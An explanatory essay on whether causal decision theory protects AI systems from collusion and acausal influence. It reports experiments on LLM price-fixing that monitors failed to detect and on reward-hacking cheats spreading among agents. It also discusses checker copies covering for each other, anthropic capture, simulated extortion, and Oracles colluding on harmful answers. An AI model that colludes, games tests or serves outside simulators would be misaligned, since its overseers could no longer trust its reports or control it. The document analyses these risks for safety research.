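In a repeated game, cooperation is at least as good as defection for a causal reasoner that gives the next round at least half the weight of this one (γ ≥ ½). Such a reasoner will cooperate with a copy or a stranger, but a myopic one, for which γ is 0, will not. Cooperation also requires that the players not know which round is the last, since a causal reasoner would defect in that round, and its partner, anticipating this, would defect in the round before. Conitzer and Oesterheld consider repetition a rather brittle basis for cooperation. In one model of players on a social network, a gradual change in conditions made cooperation collapse from all players to none.

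Language models respond to these incentives. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, told six of them to maximise their own points in the prisoner's dilemma and three other games where selfish play leaves everyone worse off. They tried each game as a single encounter and then with various arrangements that can make cooperation pay. On a scale where 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 the payoff when everyone cooperates, the averages were:

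| Arrangement | Average payoff |
|---|---|
| Single encounter | 0.07 |
| Changing partners, with information about their past play | 0.23 to 0.32 |
| Repeated play with the same partner | 0.59 |
| A mediator who can play on the models' behalf | 0.70 |
| Contracts that attach payments to actions | 0.80 |

Most of the matches were between different models, so similarity can hardly explain the gains. The models' written reasoning was usually based on their own payoff. Selection for self-interest increased cooperation under repeated play, mediation and contracts. When Tewolde and colleagues simulated a population that shifted towards the highest-scoring models, the averages for these three arrangements rose to almost 1.

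### Price-fixing between AI agents

Firms engage in tacit collusion when they keep prices high without an explicit agreement. Economists usually explain it by repetition, since each firm holds back from undercutting a rival that could retaliate later. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, tested whether language models behave the same way. They had agents based on the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 set prices in a simulated market, and used the prompt to control how far ahead each agent looked. Two patient agents settled on prices 22% above the competitive level. Two myopic agents priced at roughly the competitive level, and a mixed pair ended up 10% above it.

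The myopic agents shared a model, as the patient ones did. If correlation had kept prices high, it should have done so for the myopic pair too, since joint restraint would have raised their immediate profits. Patience therefore looks like the cause, although Keppo and colleagues stress that their experiments do not identify how the models reach their decisions. The agents also did not need to be exact copies. A larger model paired with a smaller one kept prices 21% above the competitive level, with the larger one leading and the smaller one following. Adding sellers reduced collusion more, and with five patient agents prices were 3% above the competitive level.

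Instructions to compete may not be enough to prevent this, and a monitor may not notice it. Riemer and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents*, ran two copies of a small DeepSeek model in a market where the competitive price was $1.47 and a monopolist would have charged $1.93. Told only to maximise profit, the copies charged $1.67 on average. When the prompt also told them to avoid collusion, the price rose to $1.90 while profits fell, which suggests that the instruction mostly confused them. (The more capable GPT-5.4 responded better to such prompts.)

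Riemer and colleagues then adjusted the model's internal activity directly. This moved its behaviour from almost perfect competition to strong collusion, where the copies captured 78% of the extra profit available to a monopolist. Yet a language model that read the agents' written reasoning put the probability of collusion at between 32% and 34% throughout. Seven different judges all failed to track the change. So even a checker with every reason to expose its copy could miss what the copy was doing, and CDT would not help it detect the collusion.

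High prices can even arise without a threat of retaliation. Arslan, Kim and Xiao (2026), in *Persistent Partners Raise Prices Among Learning Agents*, studied agents that set prices using a simple trial-and-error learning rule attached to a language model. Agents that kept the same partner throughout training earned more than agents whose partners changed, by 27% of the gap between competitive and monopoly profits. Keeping the same partner also raised prices when the agents could not see each other's prices and so could not punish a price cut.

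Arslan and colleagues suggest that the two learners' estimates rise together. When one tries a high price, the other briefly earns more and learns to favour whatever price it was charging. Their tests are consistent with this explanation but don't establish it, and they had not planned the comparison involving hidden prices in advance. If they are right, neither agent needs to reason about its partner, so the decision theory it would use for that reasoning makes no difference.

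### Cheating that spreads by example

Copies can also pick up bad behaviour by seeing each other's work. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave AI agents programming problems in which one test was faulty, so every correct solution failed it. The instructions forbade code written just to pass the test. An honest agent could submit a correct solution and fail, or report the fault. Most of the 17 experiments used instances of one model, GPT-5.6 Luna.

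Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated, compared with 94% of those who saw in a shared record that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat. Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours, and planted one cheater in each network. The record in these networks did not show whether the system had accepted anything, but 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour still cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

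Vaid offers two explanations. An accepted cheat may look like permission, and it shows other agents a method that works. Both involve ordinary causal influence, since one agent writes code and another reads it and acts on it. A causal reasoner ignores what its own choice would reveal about its copies, but it has no reason to ignore what they have visibly done, and a working cheat is useful information if it wants to pass the test.

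Results varied widely between models and set-ups. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. When the record showed no verdicts, a warning from an honest teammate cut the number of GPT-5.6 Luna agents that cheated from 54 of 84 to 18. When the record showed that the system had accepted the cheat, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning. Vaid recommends that systems accept work only after it passes hidden tests, and that warnings reach the team before then.

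One of the experiments is close to the situation that worried Perez and colleagues. An instance of GPT-5.6 Luna reviewed the work of other instances and approved only 1 of 172 cheats. This is encouraging, but the reviewer had little to gain from leniency, since nobody would review its work in return. Catching the cheats also did not stop them from spreading. Of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat, 59 went on to cheat, even though the cheat they saw was nearly always marked as rejected.

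Similar behaviour has appeared outside planned experiments. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes a case in which undesired behaviour seems to have spread through a swarm of agents via a message board. The agents probably found the board only because they were already looking for ways to cheat, which may have made them more willing to follow its suggestions. The Foundation knew of no evidence that any of them had tried to report or stop the others. Paglieri and colleagues, whom Vaid cites, did see agents report a cheat to their group, but the agents lacked the tools to stop it from spreading.

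### When the copies are isolated

Developers can close many of these causal routes by starting a fresh instance for each check, giving it no memory of earlier checks and no way to send messages, and showing it only the plan in question. The instances' choices would still be correlated, because they have the same weights. Correlation also affects how current models act. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde et al., 2026) found that six of nine models always cooperated in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma when told that the other player was 100% similar. CDT would be most useful as an addition to isolating the checkers.

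But neither isolation nor CDT deals with shared goals. In the example of the two checkers, each copy cared only about its own score. Suppose instead that the success of a certain plan is worth 10 points to each copy. Reporting the flaw still earns the checker 1 point, but it stops the plan. A causal reasoner stays silent because silence is worth 10 points and reporting is worth 1. It does not need to consider whether its copy would do the same, because its own silence lets the plan through.

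Whether copies share goals in this way depends on what those goals refer to. If each instance's goal is a high score for itself, the copies are potential rivals, and CDT can keep them from cooperating in a single encounter. If every instance's goal is the same change in the world, they already have reason to cooperate, and CDT does not prevent it. The second case is more worrying for anyone who fears that an AI will pursue large aims of its own.

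### Copies that ought to cooperate

Developers also want copies to work together, so they split large programming projects among many agents and train them to coordinate efficiently. Collusion is mostly cooperation that someone else objects to, though some people use the word only for secret agreements, which would exclude agents that conspire openly. On either definition, CDT does not separate the cooperation developers want from the cooperation they fear, because it removes any cooperation that depends on correlation and leaves any that depends on causal influence.

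Conitzer and Oesterheld give an example of the harm this could cause. Two agents provide a service together, and each chooses a quality from 0 to 7 for its part. The service is only as good as the worse part. Each agent receives the quality of the whole service, plus a bonus of 4 if its own part is the worse one, or 2 if the parts are equal. If both choose 7, each gets 9. But an agent that drops to 6 gets 6 + 4 = 10, and the other then has a reason to go lower still. The only stable outcome is for both to choose 0, where each gets 2 and the service is worthless, even though both agents care mainly about its quality.

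Two causal reasoners who meet once and expect each other to reason this far both choose 0. Exact copies using EDT would each expect the other to make the same choice, so both would choose 7. Developers who wanted causal reasoners could avoid the loss by removing the bonus, so that both agents cared only about the quality of the service. That works well if the goal they share is exactly what their principals want. If that goal is slightly wrong, every copy has the same error, and a causal reasoner asked to check another copy's work has a reason to let the error pass.

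## How distant agents can still influence a causal reasoner

An AI that reasons causally ignores a distant agent only while it believes that its own action cannot affect what that agent does. It may have reason to doubt this if a predictor forecasts its choice by running a copy of it, because it might be that copy. A distant agent can also change which of the AI's options has the best consequences by committing in advance to a course of action. In both cases the AI is still following CDT.

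### Being the simulation

Self-locating uncertainty is uncertainty about which of several identical-seeming situations one is in. Suppose that the predictor in Newcomb's problem makes its forecast by simulating the agent and watching which boxes it takes. The forecast would fail if the simulated agent could tell that it was simulated. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith imagines a simulated agent that sees a notice identifying it as a simulation. It could take only the opaque box, the predictor would then put $1 million in the real opaque box, and the real agent could take both boxes and leave with $1,001,000.

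An agent in this position might assign probability ½ to being the simulation. Suppose also that it wants the real copy to end up with as much money as possible, whichever copy it is itself. If it is the simulation, taking one box causes the predictor to supply the million. If it is real, taking one box loses $1,000. The advantage of one-boxing is therefore:

½ × 1,000,000 − ½ × 1,000 = $499,500

*Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) uses this calculation to show how CDT can recommend taking only one box. The agent never treats its choice as evidence about something it cannot affect. It thinks its choice determines either the prediction or the physical act, but does not know which, whereas an FDT agent supposes that its choice determines both.

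One-boxing can be better even when the agent's probability of being the simulation is far below ½. If that probability is s, one-boxing is better when 1,000,000s > 1,000(1 − s), or when s is above 1 in 1,001.

The right value of s is less clear when the predictor is fallible. Cooper and colleagues describe a predictor that tosses a coin. It fills the opaque box or leaves it empty at random if the coin lands heads, and simulates the agent and acts on the result if the coin lands tails. This makes it right 75% of the time. The agent makes one choice after heads and two after tails. Philosophers disagree about such cases. "Halfers" keep the probability of tails at ½ and split it between the two tails choices, so s is ¼. "Thirders" give each of the three possible choices equal weight, so s is ⅓.

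With a million dollars at stake, causal reasoners who are thirders and those who are halfers both favour one box. They would disagree if the opaque box could hold only $2,500. Someone judging the policies in advance would prefer one-boxing, which is worth 0.75 × 2,500 = $1,875, to two-boxing, which is worth 0.25 × 2,500 + 1,000 = $1,625. A thirder also takes one box, since ⅓ × 2,500 exceeds ⅔ × 1,000. A halfer takes both, since ¼ × 2,500 = 625 is less than ¾ × 1,000 = 750. How far a causal reasoner behaves like an updateless one thus depends on how it assigns probabilities to being each of its copies, which CDT does not specify.

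### Myopic agents that do not know when they are

Myopia does not protect against this kind of doubt. *Open Problems with Myopia* has a second version of its button, which gives the agent +1 now and takes 10 from every agent after step 1000. An agent past step 1000 would itself lose 10 by pressing. If its probability of being that late is c, pressing is worth 1 − 10c, so it refrains once c is above 10%. It does this purely for its own immediate reward, without considering what its predecessors chose. Xu and Hubinger apply the point to deception. An AI that cannot tell whether it is in training or deployed might behave deceptively because the gain in one situation outweighs the loss in the other.

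They also show that uncertainty about which action will count as whose can make selfish players cooperate. Alice and Bob play a prisoner's dilemma, but there is a 50% chance that their actions are swapped before the payoffs are calculated. With the payoffs from the earlier twin example, if one player cooperates and the other defects, each has an equal chance of getting −1 or 2, an average of 0.5. Mutual cooperation still gives each player 1, and mutual defection gives each 0. Cooperating is therefore better by 0.5 on average whatever the other player does, so two myopic causal reasoners would both cooperate even if they had never met.

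In another of their cases, one button ends the environment and gives the agent +1, and a second gives the agent -1 and its past self +10. An agent that knows it already exists takes the +1. But the past self may be simulating the agent to decide whether to let it exist. If the agent is that simulation, deferring to its past self helps cause it to exist.

### When CDT matches updateless behaviour

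The economists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein studied problems in which an agent's choice matters at several points that it cannot tell apart. They proved in 1997 that an agent using CDT can always follow the policy that looked best in advance if it also uses a general form of thirding, in which the probability of being at a given point is proportional to the expected number of times the agent will be there. Jessica Taylor, an AI safety researcher, connected this to updateless decision theory (UDT) in 2016. She stated that in a class of environments where the agent has no memory, a causal reasoner with these probabilities can also choose any policy that UDT would choose.

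Saying that a causal reasoner can follow a policy is weaker than saying that it will. It can follow a policy if, given that it follows the policy everywhere else, it could not do better by changing its current action. Several policies may pass this test, and some of them are poor.

These early results covered exact copies. Cooper and colleagues extend them to agents who merely resemble each other, with an example about twins called Dorothea and Theodora who have robbed a bank. Theodora has to decide twice, with no memory of the first occasion, and her decisions count as cooperation only if she cooperates both times. Dorothea gets 3 if both twins cooperate, 5 if she alone defects, 0 if she alone cooperates and 2 if both defect. Theodora resembles her but is more indecisive. If Dorothea cooperates with probability p, Theodora cooperates on each occasion with probability:

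F(p) = 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³

This formula would result if Theodora ran three simulations of Dorothea on each of the two occasions and followed the majority with probability 5/6. There would then be six simulated Dorotheas and one real one, so Dorothea gives probability 6/7 to being a simulation and 1/7 to being real. Cooperating may tip a majority if she is a simulation, and lowers her payoff by 2 if she is real.

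CDT then allows three policies:

| Dorothea's probability of cooperating | Expected payoff |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2.08 |
| about 0.36 | 1.68 |
| about 0.88 | 2.19 |

The last policy is the best available and the middle one is the worst. Defecting always passes the test because the other two simulations would outvote one that switched to cooperation. Dorothea would benefit only by changing her choice everywhere at once, but under CDT she considers changing it in one place at a time.

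Cooper and colleagues show that a model of this kind can reproduce the dependence if and only if the dependence is a polynomial in the action probabilities with non-negative coefficients. Models with simulations can approximate any other continuous dependence as closely as one likes. If the dependence jumps, the method can fail, and for some such problems no reasonable way of assigning the probabilities makes CDT accept the best policy.

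The results suggest that designers can't assume a causal reasoner will defect against its twin. With the right beliefs about where it is, a causal reasoner could cooperate 88% of the time. It could also settle on always defecting, and CDT doesn't determine which of the two it will do.

### Carlsmith's objections

Carlsmith rejects CDT, and he doesn't think an agent's uncertainty about whether it is real or simulated can solve the theory's problems. His first objection is that the copies may each care only about their own money. Suppose they do, and the predictor will shut the simulation down as soon as it has chosen. The simulation gains nothing from either choice, while the real agent gains $1,000 by taking both boxes. With even odds of being either, an agent does $500 better on average by two-boxing.

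In the twin prisoner's dilemma, which Carlsmith considers the strongest case against CDT, each twin also wants money for itself. Not knowing which twin it is makes no difference, because defecting benefits it either way. He adds that the twins' choices could be strongly correlated even if they know which twin they are. One may have a blue hat and the other a red one, or the copying process may have changed one twin's values so that it wants paperclips.

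A predictor also might not use a simulation. It could base its prediction on the agent's genes, or on the past choices of many similar people. Carlsmith's own conviction that one should take one box doesn't depend on simulations. He imagines practising Newcomb's problem with play money, and finding the opaque box full every time he takes it alone and empty every time he takes both. He is persuaded because he expects the same thing to happen with real money.

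Cooper and colleagues have a possible answer to the point about predictors. Perhaps an agent should identify with anything certain to act as it does, on the view that behavior is what makes something "me". It would then have to take seriously the idea that it is part of the predictor's reasoning, however the predictor reasons. Dorothea does this when she wonders whether she is inside Theodora's decision. She also wants the real Dorothea to do well even if she is not the real one herself, whereas Carlsmith's selfish twins have no such wish.

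Carlsmith counts each of these gaps against CDT because he is asking whether it gives good advice. The gaps are useful to someone who wants CDT as a safeguard, since they are the cases where a causal reasoner still ignores the correlation. The proposal to identify with anything that behaves the same way would weaken the safeguard, because it would turn nearly every accurate prediction into a reason for a causal reasoner to cooperate.

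### Paying the simulated copies

A distant agent could exploit this uncertainty. In a case raised on LessWrong, a hostile agent simulates 1,000 copies of an AI and rewards them for an action it wants the real AI to take. The real AI receives nothing, but if it thinks it may well be one of the copies, it has an ordinary causal reason to comply.

The AI does not need to be confident that the hostile agent exists. Suppose it thinks there is a 1% chance that the agent exists and runs 1,000 simulated copies of it. The expected number of simulated copies is then 0.01 × 1,000 = 10, against one real copy, so a thirder gives probability 10/11, or about 91%, to being simulated. If the action loses the AI 1 unit when it is real and earns it a reward when it is simulated, any reward above 0.1 units is enough to persuade a thirder. A halfer's probability of being simulated stays at about 1%, so the reward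 would have to be more than 99 units. With a thirder, the distant agent can make up for being improbable by running more copies.

Threats work the same way. In the earlier extortion example, complying meant losing 1 unit and the threatened loss was 1,000. If the extortionist punishes simulated copies that refuse, refusing does cause the punishment whenever the AI is one of those copies. Complying is therefore better once the probability of being simulated exceeds 0.1%, the same threshold at which an evidential reasoner gave in to a threat based on prediction alone.

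What an AI wants determines which of these schemes can move it:

| | Wants the real copy to do well | Wants a high payoff for itself, whichever copy it is |
|---|---|---|
| Predictor runs a simulation to decide what the real copy gets | can move it | cannot move it |
| Distant agent rewards or punishes the simulated copies themselves | cannot move it | can move it |

Either goal would therefore close one route and open the other. The lower left entry also has an exception, because the owner of the simulation might reward the AI with something it values outside the simulation. For example, an AI that wants to fill planets with paperclips could receive actual planets in the universe where the simulation runs.

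One proposal on LessWrong would use this exception to protect humanity. If humans survive the arrival of advanced AI in some worlds, they could simulate AIs that are about to take over and give each one a few planets if it spares its simulated humans. An AI in a world where humans lost control would then have a reason to spare them, since it might be in a simulation. The proposer could have relied on acausal trade without running simulations, but thought that running them would also persuade AIs less inclined to make such trades. Dividing the same payment among a million simulations takes almost no extra resources and makes the AI think it more likely that it is in one. The exception could therefore help or harm people, depending on who has the resources to run the simulations.

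### Reward-seeking AI and distant incentives

Much of the 2026 discussion concerns reward-seekers. These are AI systems that training has led to care about whatever produces their reward, such as the program that grades their work, instead of the task their developers intended. In February 2026, Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, which studies how to keep untrustworthy AI under control, asked whether reward-seekers would respond to incentives from distant actors.

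Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* considers how distant agents could influence a "fitness-seeker", an AI that wants to do well in training and evaluation, whether by earning reward or, for example, by getting itself deployed. Such an AI is safer in some ways than one with a grand plan, because its instances do not share a goal and people can satisfy it with few resources. But this also means that whoever ends up in power after the arrival of advanced AI could spend a tiny part of their resources on rewarding the AI systems that helped them. They could reward past actions retroactively, or use "anthropic capture", which means running enough simulations that an AI expects to be in one. If an AI thought that someone other than its developers would win, it might start working for the likely winner without ever having received a message from them.

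Redwood Research calls this plausible but quite uncertain. It expects the effect to be most noticeable when an AI does or monitors the highest-stakes work. Many actors would want to influence an AI at such moments, and the AI may already be suspicious of these moments because it has learned to look out for tests. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* speculates that an AI that cares about reward far enough into the future might behave much like one secretly working for a takeover, because it expects future AIs to reward those that contributed.

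CDT gives no protection against either method, because a later reward for a recorded action is a consequence of that action, and so is a reward inside a simulation. This also weakens the case for having one copy check another. Redwood Research argues that a checker that seeks only its own reward has no direct reason to cover for the copy it monitors. But it might do so if it expected the copy to gain power and later reward the collusion.

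Ordinary training may not remove the problem. A commenter on *Open Problems with Myopia* argues that current methods teach reward-seekers to defect in prisoner's dilemmas and refuse counterfactual muggings, provided the training includes suitable situations. The commenter was more worried about anthropic capture, because training puts little or no pressure against it. An AI that performs well to please an imagined simulator will get the same scores as one that simply wants the scores, as long as the simulator wants the behavior that training rewards.

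Redwood Research suggests giving an AI most of what it wants for as long as it appears to cooperate, and making it look likely that the developers will stay in control. Developers could also train several copies in situations that look identical, with different people designing the rewards, and deploy only the copy that learned from the developers' rewards. Redwood also suggests reading the AI's reasoning and rejecting any that appeals to outside incentives.

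Researchers are still studying whether current systems are reward-seekers. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) describe a test developed by Apollo Research and OpenAI. They train a model on invented documents about the preferences or requirements of its grader and of another authority, such as its users or the law, then check which one the model tries to please. They repeat this with versions of the model from different stages of reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to reproduce the effect in Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after such training, but did not find it. The test only covers authorities close at hand, so an AI that favored its grader over its users might still ignore a distant simulator.

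### Telling an AI where it is

One possible fix is to make the AI certain that it is not in a simulation. Armstrong suggested telling a question-answering AI that it is the one in this box, at this time, and that it should act as if this were true even if it is not. A commenter replied that a distant superintelligence could include the same instruction in its simulations. An AI trained on examples in the ordinary way could have received both its training data and its current question inside such a simulation.

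Armstrong proposed giving the AI a prior probability of zero for worlds in which another AI is simulating it. That would work against most simulators, though he conceded that it would fail against one able to simulate the whole reachable universe. The commenter pointed out that designers would have to build in this prior before training the AI, since they could not add it as part of a question. A commenter on *Open Problems with Myopia* objected similarly to the requirement that an AI always think it knows who it is. An AI could meet this requirement and still be wrong, for instance by being sure that it is in a simulation. Designers would need to give it a much more specific belief, roughly that humans built it and that no other intelligence arranged for those humans to exist. This commenter doubted that anyone can yet shape an AI's beliefs so precisely.

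### Two Oracles

Prior commitment can influence a causal reasoner even when it is certain where it is. Armstrong shows this with two Oracles, AIs that only answer questions, each designed to have no interest in manipulating its readers. Occasionally, a random event erases an Oracle's answer before anyone sees it. An automatic process then scores the unread answer, and the Oracle earns reward only in these cases.

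Each Oracle can give an honest answer or a harmful one. If people read a harmful answer, it leads them to build a hostile AI. The Oracle that wrote the answer gains nothing, because people have read it. But if the other Oracle's answer was erased, the hostile AI can ensure that the other Oracle gets a high reward for having given a harmful answer too. Each Oracle can thus raise the other's reward when its own is not at stake.

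Suppose that an honest answer normally scores 6 and a harmful one 0, but that under the hostile AI a harmful answer scores 10 and an honest one 0. Suppose also that each answer has a 1% chance of erasure. Counting only the occasions when its own answer is erased, the first Oracle expects:

| | Second Oracle honest | Second Oracle harmful |
|---|---|---|
| First Oracle honest | 6 | 0.06 |
| First Oracle harmful | 0 | 9.9 |

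Suppose the first Oracle uses CDT, the second uses FDT, and each knows the other's code. The second commits to the harmful answer. The first learns this from the code and expects 0.06 from an honest answer and 9.9 from a harmful one, so it gives the harmful answer too. The second Oracle now also expects 9.9, instead of the 6 it would have expected if both had been honest.

The second Oracle doesn't need to make a commitment before the first one chooses. It is enough that the second Oracle would give the harmful answer whatever the first one did, just as an FDT agent takes one box in the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, and that the first Oracle can work this out. The first Oracle then adapts to a fact about its surroundings. It makes no deal and ignores all correlation between the two choices, but the result for humans is the same as if it had traded.

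With the payoffs above, whether two causal Oracles would cooperate in this way depends on what they expect of each other, although Armstrong assumes they would not. A causal Oracle prefers the harmful answer once it thinks there is more than about a 38% chance that the other will give one. If two causal Oracles came to expect harmful answers from each other, both would give them, and both expectations would be correct. A commitment can reliably create that expectation. Designers also can't assume that every other Oracle is a causal reasoner, because the dangerous partner is one that somebody else built, perhaps with less care. Armstrong notes that designers who controlled all the Oracles would have easier ways to prevent collusion.

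Other designs can be influenced without any commitment. Armstrong also considers Oracles that give very short answers and are rewarded according to what happens after people read them. If each Oracle sees the earlier answers before giving its own, the first can begin a harmful message, expecting the next to continue it because a hostile AI would reward them all. Every step is causal, and CDT recommends taking part. If the same Oracles answer simultaneously, Armstrong considers CDT safe. He proposed a modified rule, anti-FDT, to make an Oracle act as though such offers did not exist.

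### Ordinary threats

He describes the second Oracle's move as closer to a trade than to extortion, since both Oracles gain. A threat uses the same mechanism to leave the victim worse off. Suppose someone demands a payment that costs the AI c and threatens a loss of L. CDT pays when:

c < L × [P(loss | do(refuse)) − P(loss | do(pay))]

Here the victim's answer affects what the threatener does next, whereas in acausal extortion it doesn't, so the difference in brackets is zero there. If the threatened loss is 100 units and refusing raises its probability from 20% to 80%, a causal reasoner will pay up to 60 units.

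Much depends on whether the threat is credible. Carrying out a threat usually leaves the threatener worse off, and by then it is too late to obtain the payment. A threatener that is itself a causal reasoner, with no reputation to protect, would therefore not follow through, and a victim that knew this could safely refuse. The threat works if the threatener is bound to carry it out, for example because it has handed the decision to a machine or is the kind of agent that always follows through. A causal reasoner gives in to such a threat, and for the same reason a committed opponent can take nearly all of a sum of money that the two have to divide.

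A causal reasoner can recognize that agents known to pay threateners receive more threats. It can still conclude that paying is better in the present case, because the threatener has already made the threat.

### What is left of the immunity

CDT protects an AI from a distant agent that only thinks about it. If Clippy is sure it is on its own planet, and Stapley cannot affect paperclips there, neither Stapley's predictions nor its commitments give Clippy a reason to make staples. CDT also gives an AI no reason to join the large-universe cooperation that Oesterheld describes, or to give in to threats of punishment in places its actions cannot affect.

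The protection is weaker against an agent that is trying to get round it. A distant agent may be able to influence an evidential reasoner just by predicting what it will do, but to influence a causal reasoner, it must make the AI believe that it runs copies the AI cannot distinguish from itself and treats them according to what they do. Running copies takes more resources, but this may not be much of a burden for a civilisation or an AI with the resources of many planets, and the AI need only think it fairly likely that somebody is doing it. Rival simulators might want opposite things, in which case the AI would side with whichever it thought ran more copies or offered better rewards.

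CDT does not make an AI immune to trade or extortion by nearer agents. An agent that can affect something the AI cares about can bargain with it, threaten it or present it with a commitment, and a causal reasoner will choose its best response to any of these.

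## What causal reasoners lose against predictors and committed opponents

An agent that follows CDT usually leaves Newcomb's problem with much less money than one that doesn't. Critics therefore ask CDT's followers, "Why aren't you rich?" They argue that if weighing only the effects of one's actions is the rational way to pursue money, people who do so should not end up poorer than people who don't.

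Causalists usually reply that Newcomb's problem is an unusual case that rewards irrationality, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The predictor gives a million dollars to people who are disposed to leave $1,000 behind. A two-boxer who finds the opaque box empty would have got nothing by taking it alone, so taking both was the best available choice. Causalists can also agree that anyone who expects to meet the predictor should first train themselves to one-box, since the training would cause the predictor to supply the million, while still holding that it is irrational to act on that training once the boxes are filled.

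In *Rationality and Success*, Greene (2013) rejects this way of separating rationality from results. He argues that a rational way of deciding is one that reliably gets agents what they value, given what they believe. Standard theories fail this test when agents are "transparent", meaning that others can reliably predict them.

### Fair and unfair problems

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that some problems reward bad theories. A predictor might pay only agents who always choose the alphabetically first option, and this would be no reason to adopt "alphabetical decision theory". They argue that Newcomb's problem is different because its predictor pays anyone who predictably takes one box, whatever their reasons.

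They informally call a problem "fair" if the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on how the agent behaves in that problem. They had not managed to construct an intuitively fair problem in which FDT does worse than a rival, or to define fairness precisely. Suppose someone copies an FDT agent and punishes anybody who acts as the copy does. The punishment depends only on behaviour, yet the FDT agent is bound to suffer it and other agents may not.

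Schwarz, who refereed their paper for a philosophy journal, objects that this idea of fairness favours FDT from the start. A causalist can say that Newcomb's problem is unfair by the same definition, because the outcome depends partly on the contents of the opaque box, which the agent cannot control. If dependence is understood evidentially instead, EDT will often beat FDT. He sees no neutral standard by which FDT always does best in fair problems.

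The result also depends on which agents one compares. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a blackmailer who sets a program to publish a secret, costing the victim $1,000,000, unless the victim pays her $1,000. She starts the program only if she predicts payment. Among victims who have received her letter, a causal reasoner pays and loses $1,000, while an FDT agent may refuse and lose $1,000,000. Schwarz thinks this is the comparison that matters, because a victim cannot choose never to have been blackmailed. Yudkowsky and Soares instead compare everyone the blackmailer considers. If she mistakes 0.09% of refusers for payers, refusers lose $900 on average, while payers always lose $1,000. If her error rate is above 0.1%, refusing loses more on average than paying, so an FDT agent pays too.

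Schwarz also describes a case where he thinks FDT does worse on either way of counting. A man is deciding whether to have children, which he knows would make him miserable. He believes his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, the son would probably not exist, and he would rather exist miserably than not at all. So FDT recommends having children, although his decision cannot affect whether he was born.

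Schwarz accepts that an engineer might reasonably ask which rule would serve an agent best over its lifetime, but he says the answer depends on the agent's surroundings and what it wants. AI designers are in the engineer's position, so they can ask what a causal reasoner would lose, and to whom, without settling which choice is rational.

### Paying for a box that is probably empty

In Newcomb's problem, a causal reasoner misses a prize but still gains money. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) presents an offer that a causal reasoner would accept even though it would lose money by doing so.

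A seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and the buyer may purchase one or neither. Yesterday the seller put $3 in each box she predicted the buyer would not take. Her predictions are right 75% of the time, and both of them know this.

Let p₀, p₁ and p₂ be the buyer's probabilities that she predicted no purchase, a purchase of box 1 and a purchase of box 2. Box 1 contains money unless she predicted that the buyer would take box 1, so:

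P(money in box 1) = p₀ + p₂

P(money in box 2) = p₀ + p₁

The three probabilities add up to 1, so these two add up to 1 + p₀. At least one box therefore has a probability of ½ or more of containing money. CDT holds this probability fixed while it considers a purchase, but the chosen box in fact contains money only when the seller was wrong:

CDT's estimate for the better box: at least ½ × $3 − $1 = $0.50

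Actual average result: ¼ × $3 − $1 = −$0.25

The causal reasoner pays a dollar for a box, and then agrees with the seller that the box is probably empty. An evidential reasoner takes the seller's accuracy into account before choosing, so it doesn't buy.

This is a more practical problem for CDT than Newcomb's. The seller makes a profit and so has a reason to look for causal reasoners, whereas hardly anyone has a reason to offer strangers a million dollars.

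In a second version, the buyer's loss is certain instead of average. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday she offers to cancel Tuesday's sale for $0.20. The buyer cannot bind itself to refuse on Tuesday and foresees that it will buy a box and lose $0.25 on average, so it pays the $0.20. It could have kept all its money by declining both offers.

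The mismatch between what a causal reasoner believes and what it calculates can also make it turn down help. In a case that Yudkowsky and Soares discuss, Death has predicted whether a woman will be in Damascus or Aleppo tomorrow, and he will come for her there. He predicts perfectly, and she knows it. Survival is worth $1,000,000 to her. For $1 she can buy a coin whose flips Death cannot predict, and letting it choose her city would give her a 50% chance of living. Without the coin she is certain to die. But CDT has her treat Death's location as independent of her choice, so she calculates that one of the two cities already offers at least a 50% chance of survival, and she doesn't buy the coin.

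### Causalist replies to the offer

The seller has to predict a causal reasoner's choices better than chance, but Oesterheld and Conitzer show that she can profit from any accuracy above 50% by adjusting the prize. If she is right 51% of the time, she can put $2.02 in the boxes instead of $3. A buyer who follows CDT then expects to gain at least one cent but loses about one cent on average. People are often this predictable. An online rock-paper-scissors program had played about 2.2 million rounds by October 2020 and reportedly won 61% more often than it lost. A seller who has the code of a deterministic program can predict it perfectly.

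The buyer could toss a coin to choose between the boxes. CDT never requires this, because under CDT a coin toss is no better than taking the better box. The seller could also watch for coin tosses and empty both boxes when she sees one.

Some causalists might say that CDT was never meant for such cases and that it is unfair to judge it by them. Oesterheld and Conitzer answer that people would still need a theory for predictable agents, including AI programs.

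Other causalists might defend the change of mind between Monday and Tuesday by comparing it to Newcomb's problem, where CDT tells people to commit to one box before the predictor studies them and to take two afterwards. But in Newcomb's problem, the agent loses its influence over the prediction once the predictor has studied it. Here the agent has no such influence to lose between Monday and Tuesday, because the seller made her prediction on Sunday.

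CDT may be repairable. An agent that chose a plan on Monday for both days, and kept to it, would not pay the $0.20, though it would still lose money on the original offer. Another repair is to have the agent consider several probability distributions and judge each option by the one least favourable to it. For each box, at least one distribution implies that the box is probably empty, so the agent buys neither.

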